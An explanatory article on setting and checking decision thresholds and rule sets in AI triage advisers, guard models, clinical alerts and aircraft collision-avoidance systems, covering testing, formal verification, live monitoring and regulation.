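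The study reused cases from a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that the tool recommended insufficiently urgent care in 33 of 64 replies about emergencies. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of this to an unstated preference for avoiding unnecessary referrals. When told that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the model reportedly behind the tool referred roughly 50% more of the emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. But lowering a threshold normally adds some unnecessary referrals, so the threshold is probably not the whole explanation, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge.

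The 64 replies also covered only two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors were in replies about an asthma attack. The tool made no such errors in 128 replies about four textbook emergencies, including stroke. It had to answer by choosing one of four letters, and *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examines how much that format contributes to apparent failures.

The scoring method can also hide a bad threshold. In a test of advice for Nigerian primary care, *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) found that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, downgraded 77 of 100 emergencies from immediate to same-day referral. The model had scored 100% on an earlier safety measure, which counted an error only if the model advised treating the patient on the spot.

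### FlexGuard: a written cut-off or a fitted one

A gate that blocks messages needs a definition of harm, and that definition varies between services. A sexual-health adviser has to answer questions that a children's homework helper should probably refuse. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores the risk of a user's message or an adviser's reply from 0 to 100, so that each service can choose its own threshold.

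A written rubric divides the scale into five bands of 20 points, from benign to extreme. Under the rubric, a strict service blocks scores of 20 or more, a moderate one 40 or more and a loose one 60 or more. A service can instead label a small sample according to its own policy and choose the threshold with the highest F1. Ding and colleagues compared the two methods on 2,000 user messages and 2,000 replies, using a separate set of 400 labelled examples to fit the thresholds. The table shows F1 as a percentage.

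| Policy | Messages: rubric | Messages: fitted | Replies: rubric | Replies: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (20) | 80.6 | 84.0 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| Moderate (40) | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 82.7 |
| Loose (60) | 76.6 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 82.4 |
| Average | 80.3 | 81.8 | 78.7 | 80.3 |

Fitted thresholds did better than the rubric's at the strict and loose levels, but slightly worse at the moderate level. The training method may explain this. Another language model scored the training examples by the rubric, and the team then rescaled the scores to 0–40 for examples already labelled safe and 40–100 for those labelled unsafe. An unsafe example with a rubric score of 50 therefore became 40 + 0.5 × 60, or 70. The rescaling changed the meaning of the threshold at 60 but not the one at 40, so a loose service that uses the rubric's threshold may block content that the rubric allows.

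The sample used to fit the thresholds came from the same collection as the test data, so these gains may not carry over to a new service. The best threshold for F1 also depends on the share of harmful items, which was half of the test set under the strict policy and a quarter under the loose one, probably far more than most advisers receive. The method can also fail. With fitted thresholds, two older guard models had an F1 of 66.7% on replies under the strict policy, the same score as blocking every reply when half are harmful.

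On other public datasets, FlexGuard's F1 ranged from 74% to 93%. Ding and colleagues used a fitted threshold where they had labelled data and a threshold of 40 elsewhere, so those results can't be used to compare the two methods of setting the threshold. All the data were in English.

### Looking up evidence in mental-health advice

Looking up documents before answering can make mental-health advice too directive or too clinical. *When Retrieval Helps* (Oh, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a system that looks up guidance only when a question seems to need it. A model first drafts a reply without documents, then rates from 1 to 5 how much the question calls for explanation, how much it calls for coping advice, and how vague the draft is. The system consults its 40 guidance documents if the mean rating is at least 3.25 or if either of the first two ratings is at least 4. A separate safety trigger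 makes it consult them regardless of the ratings.

With a threshold of 2.0 for the mean rating, the system looked up documents for nearly half of the questions. At 2.25 the share was still 38% in a set of 100 real patient questions, but from 2.5 upwards it was close to the share that set off the safety trigger, and at 3.25 it was 9%. The drop is abrupt because the mean of three whole numbers can change only in steps of a third. Moving the threshold from 2.25 to 2.5 affects only questions with a mean of 2.33, such as ratings of 2, 2 and 3, and roughly a quarter of the questions must have had that mean. If a new model gave each of them one point less on a single rating, nearly all those lookups would stop at a threshold of 2.25.

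Oh and colleagues also used 120 questions that experts had written to provoke unsafe replies. The failure counts below follow from their published rates.

| | Never look up | Threshold 3.25 | Threshold 2.25 | Always look up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups, provocative questions | 0% | 7.5% | 43.3% | 100% |
| Failures out of 120 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Overall quality, patient questions | 4.15 | 4.17 | 4.16 | 4.12 |

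Looking up documents every time clearly did worse on safety. The evidence that the gate is better than never looking anything up is much weaker, since the two failed equally often and had almost identical quality ratings. The original model, before the team trained it on counselling conversations, did not fail on any of the provocative questions, but it gave medical advice in 4% of its replies to real patients.

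The safety trigger uses fixed patterns to detect suicide, self-harm, abuse, danger to others, immediate crises and unsafe requests about medication. A match always sends the system to the safety documents. Raising the adjustable threshold to reduce lookups therefore can't switch off crisis guidance by accident, and neither can a new model that gives lower ratings. But the trigger can miss a crisis that someone describes indirectly or in another language. It also affects only what the model reads and does not bring in a person. When experts reviewed a small set of sensitive cases, they had safety concerns about 10 of the replies from the gated system, compared with 9 without lookups and 12 with constant lookups.

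ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, appeared inconsistently in tests by Ramaswamy and colleagues. For a patient who had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. It appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal patients, and more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one. OpenAI has not disclosed how the safeguard works. A fixed pattern applied to the patient's own words would at least have given the same result with or without the laboratory results.

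### A new language or a new model

Confidence thresholds set in English can let through more errors in other languages. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that assign a probability to each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful. For each model, they set a confidence threshold so that 95% of accepted answers were correct in English, then applied it to matched questions in 13 other languages. An adviser using such a threshold might refer questions that fall below it to a person.

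| | English | Average of 13 languages | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that were correct, English threshold | 95% | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| Share of answers accepted after resetting the threshold for 95% | 85% | 73% | 60% |

In Tamil, accuracy across all questions fell by 7.8 points but confidence fell by only 5.0, so too many wrong answers still passed the threshold. Resetting it with 50 labelled items per language brought the accuracy of accepted answers to 93.7% on average, and 200 items brought it to 94.7%. The labelling therefore takes fairly little work, but handling the extra referrals may take a lot, since a Tamil service would have to refer 40% of questions, up from 20% with the English threshold.

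*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends setting the threshold separately for each language, never on pooled data. If the referral rate is high, it recommends collecting more training data rather than lowering the standard. Developers who test with machine-translated questions may also underestimate the problem, because in all 23 comparisons by Du and colleagues, models did better on a language model's translations than on human translations of the same items. That study covers general tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for medical advice.

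A routine model update can change a threshold's false-alarm rate even when the language stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied a guard that reads a language model's internal activity and flags harmful questions. They set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless questions, then updated the underlying model without changing the guard. Across 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For a service that receives 10,000 harmless questions a day, that would mean about 1,500 daily false alarms instead of 100.

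The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the change in the false-alarm rate. The percentile method described earlier restored that rate without new labels, by rescoring stored harmless questions with the new model and choosing the threshold that flagged the same share of them as before.

A threshold set for one model also may not suit another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) studied assistants that decide when to offer a hint, and found that the threshold giving 2% false alarms varied more than threefold across six candidate models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared 13 guard models and found average gaps between predicted and observed risk of about 9 to 26 percentage points, so the same score from two guards can mean quite different risks.

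A threshold's false-alarm rate can also change on new material. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds set for 5% false alarms on one collection of images gave 17% to 20% on another. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that models changed their triage recommendations when patients' wording differed in clinically irrelevant ways.

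### Letting clinicians' rules decide

A developer can avoid some of these problems by keeping model scores out of the final decision. Noora Health, a non-profit, runs a WhatsApp service in India whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service identifies emergencies. A language model translates each message into English and picks out symptoms from a list of 184, along with facts such as the stage of pregnancy. Clinicians' rules, initially 231, then determine whether the message is flagged for the nurses.

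Reduced movement of the baby, for instance, is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first. A fever above 38.5°C for 24 hours is also an emergency in a high-risk pregnancy. A model update doesn't change that threshold, although a new model might extract different symptoms from the same message. The team compared four designs on 427 messages, 147 of them emergencies.

| Design | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
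|---|---|---|
| Model decides, using a list of danger signs | 57% | 65% |
| Model decides, using the clinicians' rules | 84% | 59% |
| Model extracts symptoms only, rules decide | 81% | 63% |
| Model extracts symptoms and facts about the patient, rules decide (the design in use) | 81% | 62% |

Most of the improvement came from writing down the clinicians' rules. Taking the decision away from the model made no clear difference to accuracy, but it made errors easier to trace. For example, the system missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk, and she was enrolled under general health. The remedy was to widen the rule. Sensitivity ranged from 73% in Punjabi to 87% in Telugu, but the Punjabi sample had only 11 emergencies, too few for a useful comparison.

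Since June 2026, the system has flagged 18.7% of 152,421 live messages. Nurses have marked 17.8% of those flags as false, whereas 38% were false in the test. Emergencies seem to be less common among live messages than in the test, which should make the live figure higher than the test figure. Nurses label messages under time pressure, and Jagga and colleagues don't treat their labels as definitive, so the true share of false flags may well be above 17.8%. The clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch, without a full evaluation each time. A new emergency rule is unlikely to hide an existing one, but it can add false alarms.

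### ADMITBench: judging the recommended action

An adviser in a chemical plant can identify a fault correctly and still recommend something dangerous. It might recognise that a reactor has lost cooling, but propose a change that relies on a suspect flow reading or that the operator has no authority to make. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, propose judging the action separately from the diagnosis. Their framework first checks that the recommendation is complete and rests on valid evidence. It then applies three further checks:

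- whether the adviser understood the hazard well enough to justify the action
- whether procedures and the adviser's level of authority permit the action
- whether the physical consequences stay acceptable over a set period, according to a simulation or fixed rules

ADMITBench gives no score to a recommendation that fails any check. It ranks the others by a weighted average in which permission counts for 20%. If the average alone decided, a forbidden action with full marks on everything else would score 0.80 out of 1. Holding, verifying and escalating count as valid actions, so an adviser doesn't lose marks for caution when the evidence is poor. In one test case, the adviser lacks the authority to act and must escalate.

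The checks use written rules and plant models instead of another language model's evaluation, so the same recommendation always gets the same result. But engineers must still write the procedures and safety limits for each plant, and one wrong limit can make the checks reject good advice or pass bad advice. Misra and colleagues have written profiles for only two settings, a stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column, and their white paper contains no results for any language model. They propose a larger simulated plant as the next test, to find out whether engineers can add a plant without changing the common checks.

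## Testing a rule set and watching it in use

People easily overlook a wrong limit or a missing case when they read a set of rules. Hospitals and engineers have better ways to find such errors. Some need only the text of the rules, while others need past cases, a simulator or live data.

### Gaps, contradictions and unreachable rules

Suppose a ward's software has three rules and follows the first one that applies:

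1. If the score is 5 or more, call the ward doctor.
2. If the score is 7 or more and the patient is on extra oxygen, call the emergency team.
3. If the score is below 5 and the patient is breathing air, continue routine observations.

| | Score 0–4 | Score 5–6 | Score 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing air | Rule 3 | Rule 1 | Rule 1 |
| On extra oxygen | No rule | Rule 1 | Rules 1 and 2 |

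A patient on oxygen with a score of 3 gets no advice, because no rule covers that case. A patient on oxygen with a score of 8 matches rules 1 and 2, which give different advice. The software always applies rule 1 first, so it will never call the emergency team. Moving rule 2 to the top fixes this, and a fourth rule can cover the missing case. But this kind of check can't show whether 5 and 7 are the right thresholds.

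*Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that finds gaps and overlaps automatically. It treats each rule as a box in a space with one dimension for each input. Two rules overlap where their boxes intersect, and a gap is any space outside all the boxes. Some rule sets permit overlaps if all the matching rules give the same advice, and others let the highest-priority rule decide. In the second kind, a rule can never apply if its box lies entirely inside that of a higher-priority rule. On tables of roughly 500 to 1,500 rules derived from lending data, the program found gaps in under two seconds for all but the largest.

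A logic solver can also check rules in pairs. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) proves that two rules overlap exactly when some possible case meets the conditions of both. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of rules. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) counts over 80,000 pairs in a 405-rule specification for an AI model. The roughly 4,000 alert rules at the US Department of Veterans Affairs would make about 8 million pairs.

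An early specification of TCAS II, the older airborne collision warning system, contained a contradiction. Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson used automated analysis in the 1990s to check the specification for conditions that no rule covered or that triggered incompatible rules. TCAS II has a set of thresholds, called a sensitivity level, for each altitude band. *Deterministic transitions*, a slide from the University of Washington, shows that the specification allowed a move from level 4 to either level 2 or level 5 under identical conditions. Level 2 gives no resolution advisories, while level 5 gives them earlier than level 4. The Washington team found the same contradiction independently with model checking, which works through the states a system can reach.

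Medical guidelines are harder to check because they are written in prose. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) used a language model to translate 12 Chinese guidelines into formal rules and a logic solver to compare them. The guidelines covered SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also help protect the heart and kidneys. Only 37 pairs of rules gave conflicting advice for exactly the same patients, and in another 115 a general recommendation conflicted with one for a subgroup. In 2,442 pairs, the conflict affected only patients who met the conditions of both rules, such as someone with both chronic kidney disease (a reason to give the drug) and low blood pressure (a reason not to). Guidelines that are sound for their own diseases can therefore contradict each other when a patient has more than one disease.

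The translation was the weak point. An expert audited 565 of the translated rules and found that about 20% needed correction, most often because a rule was missing a condition that the guideline only implied, for example in the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes). Even without corrections, the system reached an F1 of 0.86 for finding conflicts, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5 alone. But Xie and Du built the test set from their own system's output, so it probably leaves out many conflicts that the system missed.

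### Tests on both sides of every threshold

A rule set can pass every logical check and still differ from what its designers meant. If a programmer types "above 5" instead of "5 or more", the rule gives the wrong advice only for a score of 5. Tests with scores of 2 and 9 would miss the error, so testers should use the values on either side of each cut-off, here 4 and 5.

NEWS2 has 20 cut-offs in its five numerical measurements, so 40 test readings cover both sides of all of them. Testers also need total scores on both sides of 5 and 7, and a patient who scores 3 on a single measure. The bands on the chart can combine in 12,000 ways, few enough for a computer to try them all.

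Tests near a cut-off can also reveal gaps between scoring bands that don't matter on a paper chart. Under NEWS2, a temperature of 38.0°C scores 0 and one of 38.1°C scores 1. If an electronic thermometer sends 38.05, the reading falls between the two bands, and the software may give it no score. Missing readings need tests too, because a program that stores a blank as zero would give 3 points for a pulse that nobody measured.

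If people write the tests before the rule, they have to agree on what the rule should do. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes how a Dallas medical centre did this for an alert in its emergency department. The alert reminds nurses to check swallowing before they give an oral drug to anyone with a suspected stroke, because a stroke can impair swallowing and the patient may inhale a tablet.

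The team set out the required behaviour in spreadsheets that clinicians could review, including who should see the alert, what should trigger it and how long it should stay off after a nurse responded. A program then compared each entry with the alert's settings in the record system. Every test failed before the team built the alert, as expected. After the first build, a test failed because someone had set the alert to stay off for 2 hours instead of 24, which would have caused many unnecessary repeat alerts. The finished set of 24 tests runs in about a second, so the centre can rerun it after every change.

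These tests compare an alert's settings with its specification, so they can't find a mistake in the specification. They would probably also have missed the failure of the amiodarone alert in Boston, because nobody had changed that alert's settings.

### Replaying local records

A hospital can run a new rule on last year's records, much as air traffic centres replay recorded flights to tune their alerts. This shows roughly how many alerts each ward would have received, which events the rule would have missed and how much warning it would have given. The replay must use only information that was available at the time. If a nurse took a blood sample at eight and the laboratory reported the result at ten, a replay that uses the sample time will show the alert two hours too early.

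Replay can't show how people would have responded to an alert. Suppose a patient received antibiotics at noon, and the rule would have produced an alert at nine. The doctor might have started treatment at half past nine, dismissed the alert, or already suspected an infection.

In aviation, the same problem appears within seconds, because once a pilot starts to climb in response to an instruction, the recorded track no longer shows where the aircraft would be. Testers therefore start from recorded tracks and simulate the rest. For one early evaluation of TCAS II, MIT Lincoln Laboratory analysed about two million simulated encounters, which the FAA had generated by varying tracks recorded in American airspace. In another evaluation, the laboratory included encounters in which one pilot ignored the advice. Such simulations are only as realistic as their model of the pilot, and hospitals have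 no established model of how staff respond to alerts.

### Searching for likely failures

Random simulation is an inefficient way to find rare failures. In one large set of simulated encounters, ACAS X, the newer collision warning system, allowed a near-collision in fewer than 2 of every 10,000. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search that steers the simulation towards near-collisions.

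At each step, the search influences the random events in the simulation, such as a pilot's decision to turn or climb. A sequence of events gets a large reward if it ends in a near-collision. Otherwise it gets a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft, so a narrow miss scores better than a wide one. The search also adds the logarithm of each event's probability, which penalises unlikely events. For example, two events with a probability of 0.1 each together add −4.6, while one at 0.5 followed by one at 0.01 adds −5.3. If both sequences end in a near-collision, the first scores higher because it is twice as likely. The search keeps returning to promising sequences and varying them.

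A search for failures in prototypes of ACAS X found a near-collision from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none in the same computing time. The 18% and 25% are not failure rates, because the search was trying to cause failures and the starting positions were already likely to lead to a close encounter.

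In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft passed through the same altitude after an instruction but before the pilot responded, so a pilot told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three crews were told to fly at the same vertical rate, which did nothing to separate them. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases every aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS II.

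Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. Out of 2,700 starting positions, 10 led to a near-collision with ACAS X but not TCAS II. In a second search of the same size, 22 led to a near-collision with TCAS II but not ACAS X. ACAS X tends to alert later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A comparison of average safety would not have revealed this weakness.

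A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. These searches also assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always complied, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after a later one. The searches could not find failures caused by a pilot who took ten seconds to respond or never complied.

### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once if they meet its assumptions. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) first derives a safe region for each instruction, which is the set of relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the instruction will avoid a near-collision. The team used theorem-proving software to prove that the formulas for these regions are correct.

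They then compared the safe regions with the advice in ACAS X's table at 648,591,384,375 points. With a pilot delay of three seconds, the advice was either safe or impossible to improve at 97.7% of them. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, different advice would have been safer. The count gives rare situations the same weight as common ones, so it doesn't mean that 2.3% of real encounters would go wrong.

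In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute. A second aircraft is 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate, and will be directly above or below the first in about 22 seconds. If neither changes course, they will pass about 1,000 feet apart. But the table's advice to the first pilot is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the first aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet. The second descends about 1,110 feet in the 22 seconds, so the two pass within 70 feet of each other. Jeannin and colleagues traced this advice mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers then worked to improve.

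The proof assumes that measurements are perfect, the pilot complies, both aircraft fly straight, and the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed. The comparison covers only the points stored in the table, not the values that ACAS X calculates between them or the penalties it adds in flight. Some counterexamples may be harmless because ACAS X would correct its advice a few seconds later, and the model does not include these corrections. A point that passed the check could still be dangerous if the other aircraft turned.

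*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre in the worst possible way. They proved that the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision if the aircraft start from suitable positions. The proof requires a limit on the other aircraft's acceleration, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. It establishes that a safe manoeuvre exists, but not that ACAS X will recommend it.

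Later work has reused the original proof. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry it over to an equivalent set of formulas without starting again. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies the safe regions to neural networks that give collision-avoidance advice. The paper proves the advice safe in some situations but finds unsafe advice in others, including an instruction for a pilot to descend just after an instruction to climb.

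### Silent trials and staged release

In a silent trial, a system runs on live data without showing anyone its advice. When Basit and colleagues tried their swallowing alert this way, it did not fire when unwanted, but it missed many patients who should have triggered it. The rule checked for scheduled oral drugs, but the emergency department often ordered drugs "as needed". The specification had the same omission, so the acceptance tests could not have revealed it.

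The team corrected the rule and its test, then monitored the alert in silent mode for about 24 more hours before letting nurses see it. Nobody reported a fault afterwards, but that is weak evidence that the alert fired whenever it should. A day is also too short to test most rules. A working rule that should fire three times a day on average has a 5% chance of producing no alerts in 24 hours, and one that should fire once a week has an 87% chance.

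Silent trials are more realistic than replay because the data arrive with their usual delays and errors. Nobody sees the alerts, so the alerts can't change the outcomes that researchers use to judge them. However, patients who might have benefited from the alerts go without them during the trial, which is a reason to run it only as long as necessary.

To learn how staff respond, a hospital has to show them the alerts, and it can start with one or two wards. If it chooses the starting order at random, some wards will have the alerts while others don't for most of the rollout, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the alerts from other improvements in care. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. *Developing Clinical Decision (Support) Systems Combining the Scientific and Regulatory Perspective* (Vrijlandt, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) mentions one for the Feverkidstool, a Dutch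 tool that estimates the risk of serious bacterial infection in feverish children. A stepped-wedge trial would have made the fall in deaths at the New Jersey hospitals easier to interpret.

### Firing rates, overrides and outcomes

Once a rule is live, the hospital can count how often it fires and how often staff override it. Neither count measures whether patients do better, so the hospital also has to track outcomes and review serious events that happened without an alert.

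Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, looked for problem alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Its systems recorded 51 million alert events in hospital care from January to June 2023, but about 93% did not interrupt anyone. The team focused on the roughly 1,500 alerts that did. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the others.

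Eight of the 11 had fired at a steady rate. In a single session, a panel of more than 30 specialists reviewed the most overridden alerts and identified likely reasons for the overrides. The most frequent alert reminded doctors to verify which medicines a new patient took at home. It fired about 303,000 times, and staff overrode it 99% of the time, partly because it appeared when a doctor started the task before the pharmacist had finished. But it prompted some action about 3,600 times in six months, so removing it could do harm. The panel attributed four of the eight to regulatory requirements, which makes them hard to remove however often staff override them.

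The other three alerts had risen sharply. One warned that a patient was not in the right kind of isolation for an infection. It jumped in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and came to account for almost 10% of overridden alerts. Technical staff found no error in the rule or recent change to it. The alert was first meant for infection-control administrators, but the clinic later extended it to nurses and doctors. At the site with the most overrides, nurses considered such surveillance outside their job.

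Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to infection-control administrators, without interrupting them. The study is good evidence that a hospital can quickly find its most overridden alerts, but it doesn't show how much the redesign helped, because it gives no alert counts from afterward.

### When a rule falls silent

A rule that has stopped firing produces no overrides, so ranking alerts by overrides can't reveal it. Staff seldom notice a missing alert either, and Basit and colleagues point out that such failures can go undetected for long periods.

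Counting alerts can reveal a broken rule, but it takes a long time if the rule seldom fires. If a rule fires twice a week on average, and its alerts are independent, there is a 14% chance that it won't fire in a given week and a 0.25% chance that it won't fire for three weeks. Three weeks of silence would be strong evidence of a fault in a single rule. But if a hospital had 4,000 such rules, about 10 working ones would be silent in any three-week period. Waiting five weeks would reduce that to about 0.2, but a broken rule would then go unnoticed for five weeks. For a rule that fires once a month, meeting the same standard would take ten months. A partial failure is even harder to detect. If one of the several drug codes in a rule changes, the rule still fires for patients with the other codes.

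A quicker method is to invent a patient for each rule, one who should trigger its alert, and check every night that the alert appears. The invented patient's orders must go through the same steps as a real patient's. If the test record still contained amiodarone's old code, it would keep triggering the alert after real patients no longer did. The hospital can also compare the number of alerts with a separate count, such as the pharmacy's list of patients taking the drug.

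### When to recalibrate

Some changes should prompt a check even if the number of alerts looks normal.

| Change | Possible effect | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New monitor or laboratory test | The same patient gets a different reading | Compare old and new readings from the same patients or samples |
| New code, drug product or software version | The rule includes too few or too many patients | Repeat the acceptance tests and run invented patients through the live system |
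| New ward or different patients | The base rate or mix of patients changes | Compare predicted with observed risk, and recount true and false alerts |
| New guideline or definition of the event | The rule follows outdated advice | Find every rule that depends on the old version and reassess stored cases |
| New working practice | The alert goes to the wrong people or at the wrong time | Ask the people who receive it |

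The check may show that the threshold should stay where it is. For example, a different threshold would not have fixed the Mayo Clinic's isolation alert. A hospital should also avoid reacting to chance. If a ward expects 100 independent alerts a month, the count will usually fall between 80 and 120 through random variation alone, so a month with 115 is no reason to raise the threshold.

Someone has to be responsible for these checks. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommend that every alert have an owner after it goes live. The rules at the Department of Veterans Affairs had no owner after they went live.

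### What regulators require

In the United States, local testing is largely up to the hospital if the 21st Century Cures Act exempts the software from regulation as a medical device. If the software is a device, the manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can avoid repeated reviews by getting a "predetermined change control plan" authorised in advance. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan for AI software should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their benefits and risks. The plan can cover adjustments for a particular hospital, which could include recalibrating a threshold.

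The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, according to Vrijlandt and colleagues. An independent body must approve the software, and the manufacturer must monitor its safety and performance after release. Hospitals may use uncertified tools during a transition period that lasts until 2028. Vrijlandt and colleagues warn that the process does not confirm a tool's scientific validity, because the regulation doesn't specify what level of evidence a tool needs. A hospital therefore can't assume that a certified tool's threshold suits its patients.

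The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Their data must reflect the setting where they will be used, providers must monitor them after release, and a substantial change the provider did not plan for requires a new assessment. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026 for certain listed uses, including emergency triage, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, so a hand-set score such as NEWS2 may fall outside the Act even though a learned model that triggers the same alert is covered.
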